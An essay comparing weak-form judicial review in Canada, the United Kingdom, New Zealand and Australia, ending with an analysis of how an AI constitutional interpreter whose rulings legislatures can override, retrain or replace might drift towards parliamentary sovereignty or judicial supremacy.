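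The hypothesis of a correction after long disuse explains some of this. If anger about Quebec's early overrides faded over thirty years, politicians would find the clause usable again around the time they did. But a correction should also stop, because new overrides should cause enough trouble to discourage more. So far that has clearly happened only in Ontario in 2022. Even there, the same government had used an override in 2021 and won a larger majority the following June, which may have encouraged it to try again. Elsewhere, governments that used the clause have mostly kept their laws and stayed in office. Ontario in 2022 is a strong exception, but the record since 2018 otherwise fits better with the hypothesis that each override makes the next one easier. Eight years and four provinces are not enough to be confident about this, and a single election lost because of an override could change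 the conclusion.

Judicial declarations may be the new element in Canada. If the Supreme Court confirms in 2027 that courts can issue them, Canada's legal position will be close to Britain's, but the politics will differ. A British government that receives a declaration has usually said that its law was compatible with rights, and it can change the law without much embarrassment. A Canadian government using the override has already announced that it will keep the law whatever the Charter says. Canada is also outside the jurisdiction of the European Court of Human Rights, which can rule against Britain. Declarations will therefore probably change fewer laws in Canada than in Britain.

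Canadian declarations could still inform the vote to renew an override, which expires after five years. British declarations set Parliament no such deadline. If a court has examined the law before the override expires, legislators will have the judges' reasons when they vote again, so courts need to be quick. Blanchard's trial judgment on Bill 21 came in April 2021, early enough to inform both the 2022 election and the 2024 renewal, but the Supreme Court's came two and a half years after the renewal.

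The next few years will bring several tests. The Saskatchewan hearing is in March 2027. The first term of the override in Quebec's language law ends that summer, and that of Saskatchewan's override on names and pronouns ends in the autumn of 2028. Alberta's next election, its first since it used the clause against teachers, is due in 2027. It would also be informative if a province let its override lapse after receiving a declaration, or if a province that had used the override accepted the next ruling in the same field.

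Quebec's decision on Bill 21 in 2029 is the most important of these because so much is already known about the law. The legislature will have four opinions from the Supreme Court, ten years of experience with the ban and possibly a formal declaration. The Parti Québécois supports the law but governs without a majority, so it will need votes from another party. If the legislature renews the law after a debate that answers the judges who found a breach, weak-form review will have worked much as its defenders hoped, even though the teachers lose. If it renews the law with little debate, the five-year limit will have become a formality. If it narrows the ban, as an earlier Quebec legislature did with its sign law in 1993, that will show that the law can change even on a subject that seemed to be entirely the legislature's to decide.

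## The record in the United Kingdom, New Zealand and Australia

British, New Zealand and Australian courts cannot strike down a statute for breaching a bill of rights. In *Le nouveau modèle de constitutionnalisme du Commonwealth*, Gardbaum ranks weak-form systems by how close their law comes to judicial supremacy. Canada is closest, because its courts can invalidate statutes. Next come Britain, the Australian state of Victoria and the Australian Capital Territory, whose courts can reinterpret a statute or declare it incompatible with rights. New Zealand was originally the furthest away, because its courts had only a duty to interpret statutes consistently with rights.

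The courts' legal powers do not determine how these systems work in practice. British governments have accepted rulings more consistently than Canadian provinces have, although Canadian courts are more powerful. Australian states with laws much like Britain's have overridden rights several times, usually before any court had ruled.

### What followed 63 British declarations

British courts made 63 declarations of incompatibility between October 2000, when the Human Rights Act took effect, and 31 July 2025. The Ministry of Justice's *Responding to human rights judgments* (2025) lists what happened to each.

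| Outcome by July 2025 | Declarations |
|---|---|
| A higher court overturned it | 13 |
| Parliament had already amended the law | 5 |
| Ministers amended the law by the fast-track procedure | 11 |
| Parliament or ministers changed the law in another way | 16 |
| "Various measures" | 1 |
| Still open to appeal | 4 |
| Government has proposed a fast-track amendment | 6 |
| Government is considering its response | 7 |

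Excluding the first two classes and the four still open to appeal, 41 declarations needed a response. The law changed after 27 of them, and 13 were still pending. The remaining one, listed under "various measures", concerned prisoners' voting rights.

Eight of the 13 waiting declarations come from one dispute, over a 2023 Act that offered immunity from prosecution for crimes committed during the Northern Ireland conflict. The Conservative government that passed the Act appealed. Labour took office in July 2024 and dropped the appeal against the original declarations the same month. The change of government explains that decision at least as well as respect for judges does.

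A government can also refuse quietly, by delaying. In May 2021 a Northern Ireland court objected that people seeking legal recognition of their gender had to prove they had a "disorder". More than four years later the government said only that it would consider how to address the ruling. The law stayed in force without any minister having to defend it.

The count also leaves out what governments do before a court rules. Since 2002 ministers have introduced four bills without stating that they were compatible with Convention rights. One contained the ban on political advertising. Another, the House of Lords Reform Bill of 2012, would have barred prisoners from voting for members of a partly elected upper house (UK Human Rights Blog, *Lords Reform Bill incompatible with human rights law, says Deputy Prime Minister*, 2012). The government later abandoned it. The other two, both from 2023, concerned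 asylum and became law.

Jack Straw told Parliament in 1999 that a missing statement of compatibility means only that the minister cannot vouch for the bill, so it is not quite an admission of a breach (Hansard, 1999). Still, two such bills on asylum within nine months, after only two in the previous two decades, suggest that the governments of the day had become more willing to risk a breach on that subject.

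### Prisoners' votes and Rwanda

British law bars convicted prisoners from voting while in prison. The European Court of Human Rights held in *Hirst v. United Kingdom (No. 2)* (2005) that a ban covering nearly all of them breached the Convention, and a Scottish court made a declaration of incompatibility in January 2007. In February 2011 the House of Commons voted 234 to 22 to keep the ban. The government published a draft bill the next year, but Parliament never passed one. In 2013 the UK Supreme Court declined to make a second declaration, partly because Parliament was already considering the question.

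Late in 2017 ministers offered to let prisoners on temporary release vote, a small concession that they expected to affect about a hundred people at a time. The Committee of Ministers, through which European governments supervise compliance with the Strasbourg court, accepted this in 2018 and closed the case. The statutory ban remains, but the Ministry counts the declaration as fully addressed.

Parliament won on this subject. It disregarded a British declaration and a European judgment for more than a decade, and then the supervising body accepted much less than the judgment seemed to require. This resembles Tushnet's description of a court that declares success and withdraws, except that here a committee of governments withdrew. British compliance can be called nearly perfect only if one treats this case as an exception or accepts the Ministry's generous classification.

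The Safety of Rwanda (Asylum and Immigration) Act 2024 challenged judges more directly. The government planned to send some asylum seekers to Rwanda to have their claims decided and to remain there. In November 2023 the UK Supreme Court unanimously held the policy unlawful because Rwanda might return refugees to countries where they would be in danger. The government signed a new treaty with Rwanda that added safeguards, then asked Parliament to pass the Act, which required officials and courts to treat Rwanda as safe. The Act also excluded much of the Human Rights Act from these cases, but courts could still make a declaration of incompatibility.

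The Act prevented judges from deciding whether Rwanda was generally safe, a question on which they had just ruled against ministers. Supporters could say that the treaty had changed the facts since the judges heard the evidence, but if so, the government could have returned to court and proved it. Parliament passed the Act in April 2024. Labour won the election that July and cancelled the scheme before any forced removal to Rwanda, and Parliament repealed the Act in 2025. The Ministry's list contains no declaration of incompatibility against the Act.

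The Rwanda episode does not appear in the compliance figures because the Supreme Court's ruling was an ordinary judgment against a policy. It is still the clearest recent example of a British Parliament rejecting what judges had decided about people's safety. The law lasted less than two years, which fits the idea of correction, but many other issues helped decide the election.

### Why compliance has two readings

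To a scholar who sees judicial supremacy in Britain, the declaration of incompatibility is in effect a delayed power to strike down laws, because compliance is nearly complete. Governments that dislike a declaration usually appeal, and higher courts overturned 13 (22 per cent) of the 59 declarations that were no longer open to appeal. Appeal was therefore the most reliable way for a government to escape a declaration.

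Kavanagh interprets the same conduct as comity. Appeals are also consistent with her interpretation, since a government that respects courts would raise its objections in court first.

One case offers limited evidence that governments comply with declarations of incompatibility even when they disagree with them. In 2010 the UK Supreme Court upheld a declaration against a rule that kept serious sex offenders under police notification requirements for life with no chance of review. The Home Secretary, Theresa May, told Parliament that the government was appalled. It complied anyway, although few voters would have objected if it had refused, and adult offenders may now ask for a review after fifteen years.

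This is good evidence of a sense of obligation, though the government would probably have lost in Strasbourg if it had refused. It also gave up little, because the police make the first decision on review and can keep an offender on the register. Prisoners' votes and Rwanda required larger concessions on subjects that governments had made prominent. British practice looks like the earlier example about police searches, in which an override cost of 20 makes rulings final on small disagreements but not on large ones.

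Comity also has the most trouble explaining prisoner voting and the Rwanda Act. Kavanagh's presumption gives way in exceptional circumstances, but strong dislike of letting prisoners vote hardly qualifies, and Parliament showed little respect for the court it contradicted when it passed the Rwanda Act. A strict account of judicial supremacy cannot explain why Parliament won either time. The best reading is that rulings are nearly final on most subjects and contestable on a few.

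### Ending the British system by choice

Britain's two main right-wing parties now propose to leave the European Convention on Human Rights. Self (2026), in *Badenoch orders Tory candidates to sign 'covenant' on leaving ECHR and scrapping net zero*, reports that on 27 November 2026 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, made support for leaving a condition of standing for the party at the next election. The party had announced in October 2025 that it would also repeal the Human Rights Act. Jones (2026), in *The Conservatives have followed Reform UK in pledging to strip away our human rights protections*, notes with dismay that Reform UK made its own pledge first.

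The United Kingdom could leave the European Convention on Human Rights on six months' notice and keep the Human Rights Act, which is a British statute. British courts could then still declare legislation incompatible with Convention rights, but a government that lost would no longer have to worry about a further case in Strasbourg. If governments kept complying with the declarations, that would be strong evidence that they do so out of comity. Repealing the Act would end weak-form review altogether.

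Repealing the Human Rights Act would return Britain to parliamentary sovereignty, the outcome that Tushnet called degeneration. But he described a gradual change under a law that stayed the same, whereas repeal by statute after a manifesto promise would be a deliberate decision. The campaign for repeal is largely about immigration and the European Court of Human Rights, so it would be rash to blame the Act's design, though it is possible that parties that rarely feel free to reject a single ruling come to attack the whole arrangement.

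The Labour government is trying something less drastic. It says it is committed to the Convention but wants it to "evolve". Its Immigration and Asylum Bill, introduced on 30 June 2026, sets out how courts must interpret the right to respect for family life, according to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Legislative Scrutiny*. The Home Office's *Migrants exploiting human rights laws targeted in fresh reforms* (2026) explains that the bill limits family life, in most cases, to close relatives who live together. In October the government added a rule requiring courts to consider how long and how often a parent has been in contact with a child.

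If Parliament passes the bill, it will have given its own reading of a right in one field and left the judges' authority intact elsewhere. This is much closer to the purpose of weak-form review than the Rwanda Act was. A judge could still declare the statutory definition incompatible with the Convention. Ministers could then amend the definition or keep it, and their choice would be informative.

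### How New Zealand's courts acquired declarations

New Zealand's Bill of Rights Act requires judges to apply a statute even if it conflicts with rights, and does not mention declarations of inconsistency. In *Moonen v. Film and Literature Board of Review* (2000), the Court of Appeal suggested that a court could nevertheless say that a law was inconsistent with the Act. Gardbaum treats this case as the point when New Zealand judges seemed to acquire that power.

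The following year, Parliament gave a narrower power to a specialist body, the Human Rights Review Tribunal. According to a New Zealand Government disclosure statement, the tribunal could declare an Act inconsistent with the right to be free from discrimination. It remained unclear whether ordinary courts could do the same for other rights.

In 2010 New Zealand's Parliament extended a voting ban from prisoners serving three years or more to all sentenced prisoners, although the Attorney-General had formally reported that the bill breached the right to vote. In 2015, in a case brought by the prisoner Arthur Taylor, the High Court declared the ban inconsistent with that right. The Attorney-General argued that judges could not make such a declaration without express authority from Parliament. In *Attorney-General v. Taylor* (2018) the Supreme Court disagreed by three votes to two. The majority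 reasoned that a court which finds a breach can ordinarily declare it, and that the Bill of Rights Act only forbids judges to refuse to apply the law. Four Canadian judges reasoned in much the same way in 2026.

Instead of asking Parliament to abolish the courts' new power to declare legislation inconsistent with the Bill of Rights Act, the New Zealand government created a procedure for responding to declarations. It was meant to help ministers and Parliament consider a declaration and respond "if they think fit", in the words of the New Zealand Law Society's *Bill allows declaration of inconsistency with NZBORA*. The resulting 2022 statute requires the Attorney-General to notify Parliament within six sitting days after a declaration becomes final. The government must present its response within six months, but may respond that it will do nothing.

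New Zealand began with the mildest form of review. Judges strengthened it, and Parliament accepted the change and required governments to respond publicly to declarations. In legal terms, this moved the country further from pure parliamentary supremacy, a shift that Tushnet's thesis does not predict. Parliament's handling of declarations has been less encouraging for defenders of weak-form review.

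### What New Zealand's Parliament did with them

In 2020 a Labour-led government restored the vote to prisoners serving less than three years. The declaration was one reason for the change. Another was that the Waitangi Tribunal, which investigates breaches of New Zealand's founding treaty with Māori, had criticised the ban in 2019 because it fell heavily on Māori. A third was that National, the party that passed the ban, had lost office in 2017. National returned to government in 2023, and in 2025 its coalition introduced a bill to restore the total ban. The Attorney-General again reported that this would breach the right to vote.

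The courts' view has not changed since 2015, but the government's has changed each time a different party took power. The legislature has therefore both accepted and rejected the judges' reading in one field, which meets part of the test for a working middle. But if Parliament changes its mind only when power changes hands, judges are supplying arguments to one side and have little independent influence.

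The other case, *Make It 16 Incorporated v. Attorney-General* (2022), was brought by a youth campaign over the voting age. The Supreme Court declared that the minimum age of 18 was inconsistent with the right to be free from age discrimination. That right applies from the age of 16, and the government had not justified excluding 16- and 17-year-olds. Within hours of the judgment, Jacinda Ardern, then prime minister, promised a bill to lower the age.

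For general elections, however, lowering the voting age in New Zealand requires the votes of three quarters of all members of Parliament or a majority in a referendum. National opposed the change, so the bill had no chance of passing, and Ardern's successor dropped it in March 2023. His government instead introduced a bill to lower the age for local elections, which needed only an ordinary majority. The National-led government withdrew that bill in January 2024, and the voting age is still 18.

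The voting age stayed the same for general elections because changing it requires a special majority. An ordinary majority could have passed the local bill at any time, but a new majority abandoned it. Both governments responded to the declaration as the law now requires, and neither lowered the age. The drafters of the 2022 statute promised only a public answer, and the procedure produced one without producing compliance.

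### Overrides in Victoria and Queensland

Australia has no national bill of rights, but the Australian Capital Territory adopted its own by statute in 2004, followed by Victoria in 2006 and Queensland in 2019. In Victoria and Queensland, courts can declare a statute incompatible with rights. The legislature can also override rights by an express declaration, which lapses after five years unless renewed. Under both laws, overrides are meant only for exceptional circumstances.

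Victoria used the power at least three times in its first dozen years.

- In 2014 it protected a scheme for regulating lawyers jointly with New South Wales, so that one state's rights law would not disrupt common rules.
- The same year it protected a law that kept Julian Knight, who had murdered seven people in a Melbourne street in 1987, in prison unless he was dying or seriously incapacitated.
- In 2018 it protected a similar law about Craig Minogue, who had taken part in the fatal bombing of a police headquarters in 1986.

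Victoria's first override declaration was technical and provoked little argument. The laws on Knight and Minogue each named one prisoner. In Knight's case, the state parliament also exempted the override from the usual five-year limit, so legislators would never have to vote to renew it. In June 2018 the High Court of Australia held that an earlier parole restriction did not cover Minogue, and within two months the state passed a law that did. The court based its decision on the wording of the statute, not on Minogue's rights.

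Judges in Victoria have had little influence through declarations. The state's Court of Appeal made one in 2010 against a drug law that required an accused person to disprove possession, but the High Court set it aside the following year.

Queensland did not use its override for the first three years. In March 2023 a Labor government used it to make breach of bail a crime for children. The government used it again that August to let the authorities hold children in police cells and adult prisons, soon after a lawsuit exposed that some of this detention was unlawful. The conservative government elected in October 2024 used the override that December for the first of its "adult crime, adult time" laws, which let courts sentence children as adults for serious offences, and again in May 2025 to add more offences.

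The Queensland Department of the Premier and Cabinet's *Human rights* instructs anyone introducing a bill to explain the nature and extent of any incompatibility. The Attorney-General was unusually frank when she introduced the first sentencing bill in November 2024, conceding that the new sentences would be more punitive than community safety required. Tushnet and Waldron thought politicians would avoid section 33 because it makes them look as if they are violating rights. Queensland's government said outright that it was violating rights and went ahead, apparently without political damage. The wording of an override may therefore deter politicians much less when the people affected are unpopular.

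Queensland's use of the override looks more habitual than any other outside Canada. Governments of both main parties used it on the same subject four times in just over two years, and each use made it harder to call the next one exceptional. Judges had no chance to persuade anyone, because no court had declared any of these laws incompatible.

### The four countries compared

| Country | Form of review | Use of the override | Compliance with rulings | Drift |
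|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Courts strike laws down; legislatures may override some rights for five years at a time | Never by the federal Parliament; about two dozen times by provinces, mostly Quebec | High federally; varies by subject in the provinces | None federally, where rulings were final in effect from the start; towards parliamentary sovereignty in some provinces since 2018 |
| United Kingdom | Courts reinterpret laws or declare them incompatible; the law stays in force | No formal procedure; Parliament kept the prisoner voting ban and passed three Acts without a compatibility statement | Law changed after 27 of 41 declarations needing a response; 13 pending in July 2025 | Near judicial supremacy on most subjects; towards parliamentary sovereignty on asylum in 2023–24, then partly reversed |
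| New Zealand | Courts reinterpret laws and, by their own decision, declare them inconsistent | No formal procedure; Parliament sometimes passes bills reported as breaching rights | Partial on prisoners' votes, with a later bill to reverse it; none on the voting age | Legal form has moved towards the middle; Parliament still decides outcomes |
| Australia | No national bill of rights; two states and a territory have systems resembling Britain's | At least three times in Victoria and four in Queensland | Too few rulings to judge; the High Court set aside Victoria's declaration | Towards parliamentary sovereignty on youth crime in Queensland; no clear trend in Victoria |

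Prisoners' voting rights allow the closest comparison, because courts in Canada, Britain and New Zealand all objected to a ban. In Canada section 33 does not cover voting rights, so the Supreme Court's ruling was final, and prisoners have voted since 2002. Britain made a token concession. New Zealand gave some prisoners the vote and then moved to take it back. British and New Zealand prisoners did much worse than Canadian prisoners because the legal form of review mattered a great deal here, which counts against the view that weak-form review is only strong-form review under another name.

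The burden of inertia seems less important than it first appears. It favours the legislature in both Britain and New Zealand, yet British governments usually act on a declaration, and New Zealand governments have done so in one of the two cases described here. Two cases are too few to establish a rate, but they suggest that governments delay when they want to, and that the option to delay cannot by itself explain why most British governments have chosen to act.

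The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg may better explain Britain's compliance. Only Britain faces a binding international judgment if it leaves a declaration unanswered, and only Britain has a long record of compliance. The comparison with Victoria supports this explanation, since its courts have nearly the same powers but no international court behind them. But Britain also has many more declarations, a longer habit of answering them and a professional civil service that tracks each one, and a comparison of four countries is too small to separate these influences. The Strasbourg court also failed to secure the vote for prisoners. Outside pressure appears to make defiance politically harder, but not impossible.

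The subject of a law helps explain whether legislatures accept rights protections. Those that rejected them did so mainly over prisoners, asylum seekers, young offenders, religious minorities and transgender people, while the British governments that complied were often changing rules on pensions, benefits or marriage that few voters noticed. The main exceptions are laws on language in Quebec and strikes in Ontario and Alberta, which affected large, organised groups. Children in custody in Queensland were neither numerous nor organised, and both main parties competed to be stricter with them.

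## What the thesis predicts for an AI interpreter whose rulings can be overridden

Suppose a country lets an AI system decide what its constitution requires in particular cases, and the legislature may override each ruling by an ordinary vote. This AI interpreter would take the court's place in weak-form review. Tushnet wrote about judges, but several of his mechanisms would operate no matter who gave the rulings, because they depend on things like the legislature's limited time.

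His thesis predicts that weak-form review by an AI interpreter would be less stable than weak-form review by judges. The direction of drift depends mainly on who controls the system. If the legislature cannot alter it, the number of rulings should push the country towards a machine version of judicial supremacy. If the legislature can alter it, changing the system will usually be easier than overriding it, and the country should drift towards parliamentary sovereignty. No country has tried this, so most of the argument rests on analogy. Researchers have tested only the related question of how often officials depart from an algorithm's advice.

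### Who has analysed something similar

Scholars have mostly studied the parts of this arrangement separately. *Artificial Intelligence and Constitutional Interpretation* (Coan and Surden 2025) considers judges who ask a large language model (a text-generating system such as ChatGPT) to decide constitutional cases. A judge might choose the interpretive method or leave that choice to the model. Coan and Surden doubt that Supreme Court justices would give up so much power, but they expect overloaded lower courts to find the temptation irresistible in routine cases, probably behind "a fig leaf of independent human judgment". They write about the United States, where no legislature can override a constitutional ruling by ordinary statute.

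In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any task as well as a person, would make it feasible to preserve an institution's goals for millions of years. One of their schemes stores the goals as one or more artificial minds and starts up a fresh copy to judge each unclear case. They don't argue that such permanence is desirable, but they think it might be good for an institution to resist all change "except for a few endorsed sources of change, such as democratic voting", an exception that would cover an override.

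Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) describes a scenario with no override. A dominant world power gives an AI system the goal of enforcing a constitution, and military and police AI systems turn to it when the constitution's meaning is disputed. This would be strong-form review by an interpreter that, unlike human judges, never retires.

AI companies already use a method called Constitutional AI, in which developers write a set of principles and train a model to interpret them and apply them to its own outputs. The company can rewrite the text and retrain the model whenever it likes. By Tushnet's standard for easily amended constitutions, the company is sovereign. A contributor to Lawfare points out that these texts did not come from a democratic process and that no outside body settles disputes about what they mean. *Living constitutions* (2026) proposes that the public help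 write and revise such a text, but treats who should have custody of it as an unsolved problem. It also warns that a constitution that changes too easily loses its function.

Many lawyers reject the idea of an AI judge. *Justice Not Found* (Paar, 2026) disputes the arguments of scholars who would allow one. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Constitutional Adjudication* (Al-Billeh, Khashashneh et al., 2026) compares practice in Europe, the United States and several Arab countries, and concludes that AI only assists courts at present and cannot replace constitutional judges. The rest of the argument assumes that a country has adopted an AI judge despite these objections.

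### Ten thousand rulings a year

Hogg and Bushell counted about three federal rulings a year in Canada, so Parliament could have found time to override most of them if it had wanted to. An AI interpreter could issue rulings far faster than any legislature could respond.

Suppose an AI interpreter gives 10,000 rulings a year and the legislature disagrees with 5 per cent of them, or 500, but has time to override only 10. The other 490, or 98 per cent of the rulings the legislature disagrees with, remain in force. These numbers are invented, but they show that a shortage of time is enough to produce this result, even if voters would not punish an override and legislators do not respect the interpreter.

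The figure of 98 per cent overstates the loss if some rulings matter much more than others. If the ten that the legislature overrides account for half of everything at stake in the 500, it recovers half of what it cares about. But somebody has to read the rulings to choose well. At fifteen minutes each, 10,000 rulings take 2,500 hours, more than a year's work for one person but manageable for a small staff. A legislature might prefer to have another AI system sort them, but *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that people can see less of what is happening as one AI system does more of the work of supervising another.

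The legislature could also override a reading of the constitution instead of a single ruling. Suppose the 500 rejected rulings come from 25 disputed readings, each applied in 20 cases. Ten overrides would then displace 200 rulings, and 60 per cent of the rejected rulings would stand instead of 98 per cent. The legislature would have a real say, though the interpreter would still usually prevail.

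A growing number of rulings could also have the opposite effect, because a legislature that can't answer them one at a time may decide to answer them all at once, as Quebec did in 1982. Allowing only narrow overrides would therefore favour the interpreter, while allowing blanket ones would make it easy for the legislature to abolish review in a single vote.

### Retraining as a substitute for override

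A government that dislikes a court's rulings can try to change the judges' minds, or wait for them to retire and appoint others. Both take years, and the public can usually see what is happening. A government that controls an AI interpreter could adjust its behaviour through further training or replace it with a newer model. Developers often replace models for ordinary technical reasons. New versions of both models that Coan and Surden tested came out as their article was going to press. A routine upgrade could therefore change how the interpreter reads the constitution.

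In the earlier example about police searches, each override cost the legislature 20 points. Suppose that retraining the interpreter on that subject costs 60 points once, in money and public criticism, and that its later rulings then match the legislature's view. Retraining then costs less than four overrides, so a legislature that rejects 500 rulings a year would rarely use the override. A high volume of rulings therefore protects the interpreter only if the legislature cannot retrain it.

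Retraining could weaken review without anyone planning it. Engineers might treat each override as a correction and train the system to avoid similar "mistakes". The interpreter would come to predict what the legislature wants, and overrides would become rarer. The record would look like growing agreement between the two, but the effect would be the same as a court's retreat.

A government might even get its way without retraining the model. Coan and Surden asked GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus the questions from two recent Supreme Court cases, on abortion and on race in university admissions. The models gave similar answers, but the answers varied with the wording of the question. Both models reversed themselves in every case when given standard counterarguments. Those were 2024 models, and the result may not hold for current ones.

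Coan and Surden argue that, whatever the model, somebody has to choose the question, the method of interpretation, and how clear a text must be before it counts as having a definite meaning. They propose a "law of conservation of judgment", under which a value judgment removed from one stage of interpretation reappears at another. If the government's lawyers write the questions for the interpreter, much of the judgment will be theirs.

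One possible advantage of an AI interpreter over a court is that outsiders might more easily tell whether it was persuaded or just backed down. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests starting several copies of an AI system's original version, giving each the evidence and arguments in a different order, and comparing their answers. Suppose the legislature publishes its reasons for rejecting a ruling. If copies of the original interpreter change their answer when given those reasons, whatever the order, the reasons probably account for the change. The retraining accounts for it if only the retrained version gives the new answer. This test wouldn't work on a human judge, who can't hear the same case again without remembering it.

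*Persistent Path-Dependence* proposes a similar check and compares it to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what they meant. But nobody has tried the method on constitutional disputes, and it depends on keeping an original version that the government cannot alter. Finnveden and his co-authors also acknowledge that when a system has learned new facts, it can be hard to tell whether a different judgment is drift or a proper response to those facts.

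### Comity without reciprocity

Comity probably carries over worst, because in Kavanagh's account it depends on restraint by both sides. A court whose rulings politicians keep discarding may become less willing to give them the benefit of the doubt. An AI interpreter can't respond this way unless its designers build in that ability. They could train it to respect the legislature's choices, but the legislature would then keep that respect however it behaved. Free Systems' *The Enlightened Absolutists* attributes the success of England's constitutional settlement of 1688–89 to powerful people having incentives to comply with it. Legislators would need some comparable incentive to show restraint towards an AI interpreter.

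Part of Kavanagh's case still applies when the interpreter is an AI. A person who wins a case and then loses the benefit to an override has the same grievance whether a judge or a machine gave the ruling. Legislators could refrain from overriding rulings out of respect for litigants, though this is a duty to citizens and not to the interpreter.

The political damage from overriding is harder to predict. If voters came to think an AI system was far better than legislators at interpreting rights, an override would look like a deliberate mistake. But *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) notes that people may see human decisions as morally better and more legitimate than algorithmic ones. A politician could then present an override as a defence of self-government, and that would be easier than explaining why judges should not have the last word. Voters seem more likely to prefer human decisions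 at first, but that could change as they got used to the system.

The table sets out how the main mechanisms carry over.

| Mechanism | Effect with human judges | With an AI interpreter | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortage of legislative time | Rulings stand | Stronger, because there are many more rulings | Arithmetic on invented numbers |
| Veto points | Rulings stand if the law is invalid until the legislature acts | Unchanged | Analogy |
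| Wording that seems to admit a violation of rights | Rulings stand | Weaker if voters distrust machines, stronger if they trust them | Analogy |
| Pressure from an international court | Rulings stand | Unchanged if that court still hears cases; otherwise fails | Analogy |
| Open-ended orders that become detailed | Courts gain control | Stronger, because the system could check compliance every day | Analogy |
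| Compliance on paper | Government escapes the ruling | Unchanged, because the system relies on officials for information | Analogy |
| Retreat by the interpreter | Legislature gets its way without an override | Much stronger if the government can retrain the system | Analogy, with some tests on 2024 models |
| Routine overrides | Legislature disregards rulings | Stronger if an override needs no vote or reasons | Field studies of bail and sentencing |
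| Comity | Legislature holds back | Mostly fails | Analogy |

### When officials can ignore an algorithm

The field studies concern risk assessment tools. In many American courts a tool uses facts such as a defendant's age, charges and criminal record to estimate the chance that the defendant will miss a court date or commit another crime. Judges see the estimate, often with a recommendation, before they decide on bail or a sentence. *Judging Risk*, a study of how judges use the tools, stresses that judges may disregard them because states have made them advisory, so in effect each judge has a private override.

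Kentucky required judges to consider such a tool in 2011. The American Constitution Society (2018) calculated that if judges had always followed the associated recommendations, the pretrial release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points. It rose by 4 points, from 63 to 67 per cent. The median judge departed from the recommended default about two thirds of the time.

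The Intercept (2020) reported that more than half of even this small improvement had disappeared by the beginning of 2016, and that nobody monitored how judges used the scores or penalised judges for ignoring them. According to figures in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026), the release rate outside rural areas fell from about 70 per cent in January 2010 to 55 per cent in January 2016. The tool can't have caused every change in bail over those six years, but it clearly did not commit judges to releasing more people.

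Kentucky also provides evidence of deference. Albright studied bail decisions there from 2011 to 2013, when the risk predictions given to judges stayed the same but the recommendations attached to them changed. The recommendations affected bail independently of the predictions, so judges who often ignored the tool still responded to what it presented as the normal outcome. A recommendation may partly protect a judge from blame if a released defendant commits a crime, or it may just save effort.

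Virginia's experience with sentencing resembles Kentucky's with bail. Judges there gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores. But they were lenient towards young defendants whatever their score, and they relied on the tool less over time.

The best-designed study is a randomised trial of a bail tool called the Public Safety Assessment, covering 1,891 cases. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, describe it as the first field experiment of its kind. Judges who saw the tool's recommendation followed it 70 per cent of the time, but they wrongly released or wrongly detained people at rates not significantly different from those of judges who did not see it. The 70 per cent figure does not measure deference, because judges would have agreed with many of the recommendations anyway. Compliance rates for court rulings are ambiguous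 in the same way. *Triage Score* (2026) uses another randomised trial of the same tool to develop better scores.

After reviewing this and other research, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the tools have had at most modest effects and that judges do not seem to rely on them too heavily. Nearly all the studies are American, and most concern simple statistical formulas.

Spanish police seem to behave differently. They use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman who has reported abuse by a partner will be attacked again. The Eticas Foundation, which audits algorithms, reported in 2022 that officers could raise the score but not lower it, and that they left it unchanged in about 95 per cent of cases. In some of those cases the officers must have agreed with the score. But they also have less power to depart from a score than Kentucky's judges do, and may expect to answer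 for the result if they change it.

Neither following an algorithm's recommendations nor overriding them is reliably better. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study of 62 judges in which some made better decisions than the algorithm would have, apparently because they noticed useful facts that the tool did not record, while others made worse ones. In Kentucky, judges were more likely to override a moderate score and demand cash bail when the defendant was Black. Like a legislature's power to override a court, a judge's power to override an algorithm can correct errors or reintroduce prejudice.

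Overrides can also be hard to see. Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people who work in pretrial systems and observed eight jurisdictions. She found that the officers who administer the tools, as well as judges, may override the results. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites fieldwork in a police department and a criminal court in which the tools moved discretion to less visible parts of the organisation instead of removing it. If ministers or civil servants could quietly decline to apply an AI interpreter's rulings, we could learn little from the legislature's formal override about whose interpretation prevailed.

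These findings count against the common assumption that people simply defer to machines. They suggest that when officials can depart from advice without a vote, explanation or publicity, many do so, and some do so more often over time. That habit would lead a weak-form system to parliamentary sovereignty.

But a legislature's override is a collective public act, and it takes far more effort than setting bail in one case. The bail tools produce a score or recommendation, while an AI interpreter could produce a persuasive written opinion. Coan and Surden warn that such text can conceal the value choices behind it from the officials who use it. Legislators would also have less evidence than bail judges about whether their overrides were improving matters. It eventually becomes clear whether a released defendant returned to court, but no later event can show whether a ruling on religious dress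 was correct.

### Features that might keep the arrangement in the middle

The obvious way to deal with volume is to reserve the legislature's time for disputed readings and send mistakes in individual cases elsewhere. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* gives two reasons for letting a person override an algorithm: errors in the data and unusual facts. Neither requires a vote of the legislature, because a human judge could correct such cases on appeal. A committee could group the remaining disputes by the reading at issue. Those judges would need limited powers, or they would become the real interpreters.

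Expiry dates protect against degeneration, since each override comes up for debate again, but they work badly when there are many rulings. Suppose an override lasts five years, renewing one takes as long as passing a new one, and the legislature has time for ten such votes a year. After five years it would have 50 overrides in force. From then on, renewing the ten that lapsed each year would use up all that time, so it could never have more than 50 in force, while hundreds more rulings it disagreed with would accumulate every year. A country with an AI interpreter would need longer terms, or a quick renewal procedure for overrides that nobody contests. The quick procedure would weaken the protection, because contested and uncontested renewals might come to look alike.

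Requiring a recorded vote for each override may also guard against degeneration. The evidence from Kentucky makes the requirement more attractive, because judges there could depart from the tool without explaining themselves and usually did. But no study has compared Kentucky with a similar system that required a public vote, so we can only guess at the effect. The requirement would also worsen the shortage of time, which is another reason for each vote to cover a reading rather than a single ruling.

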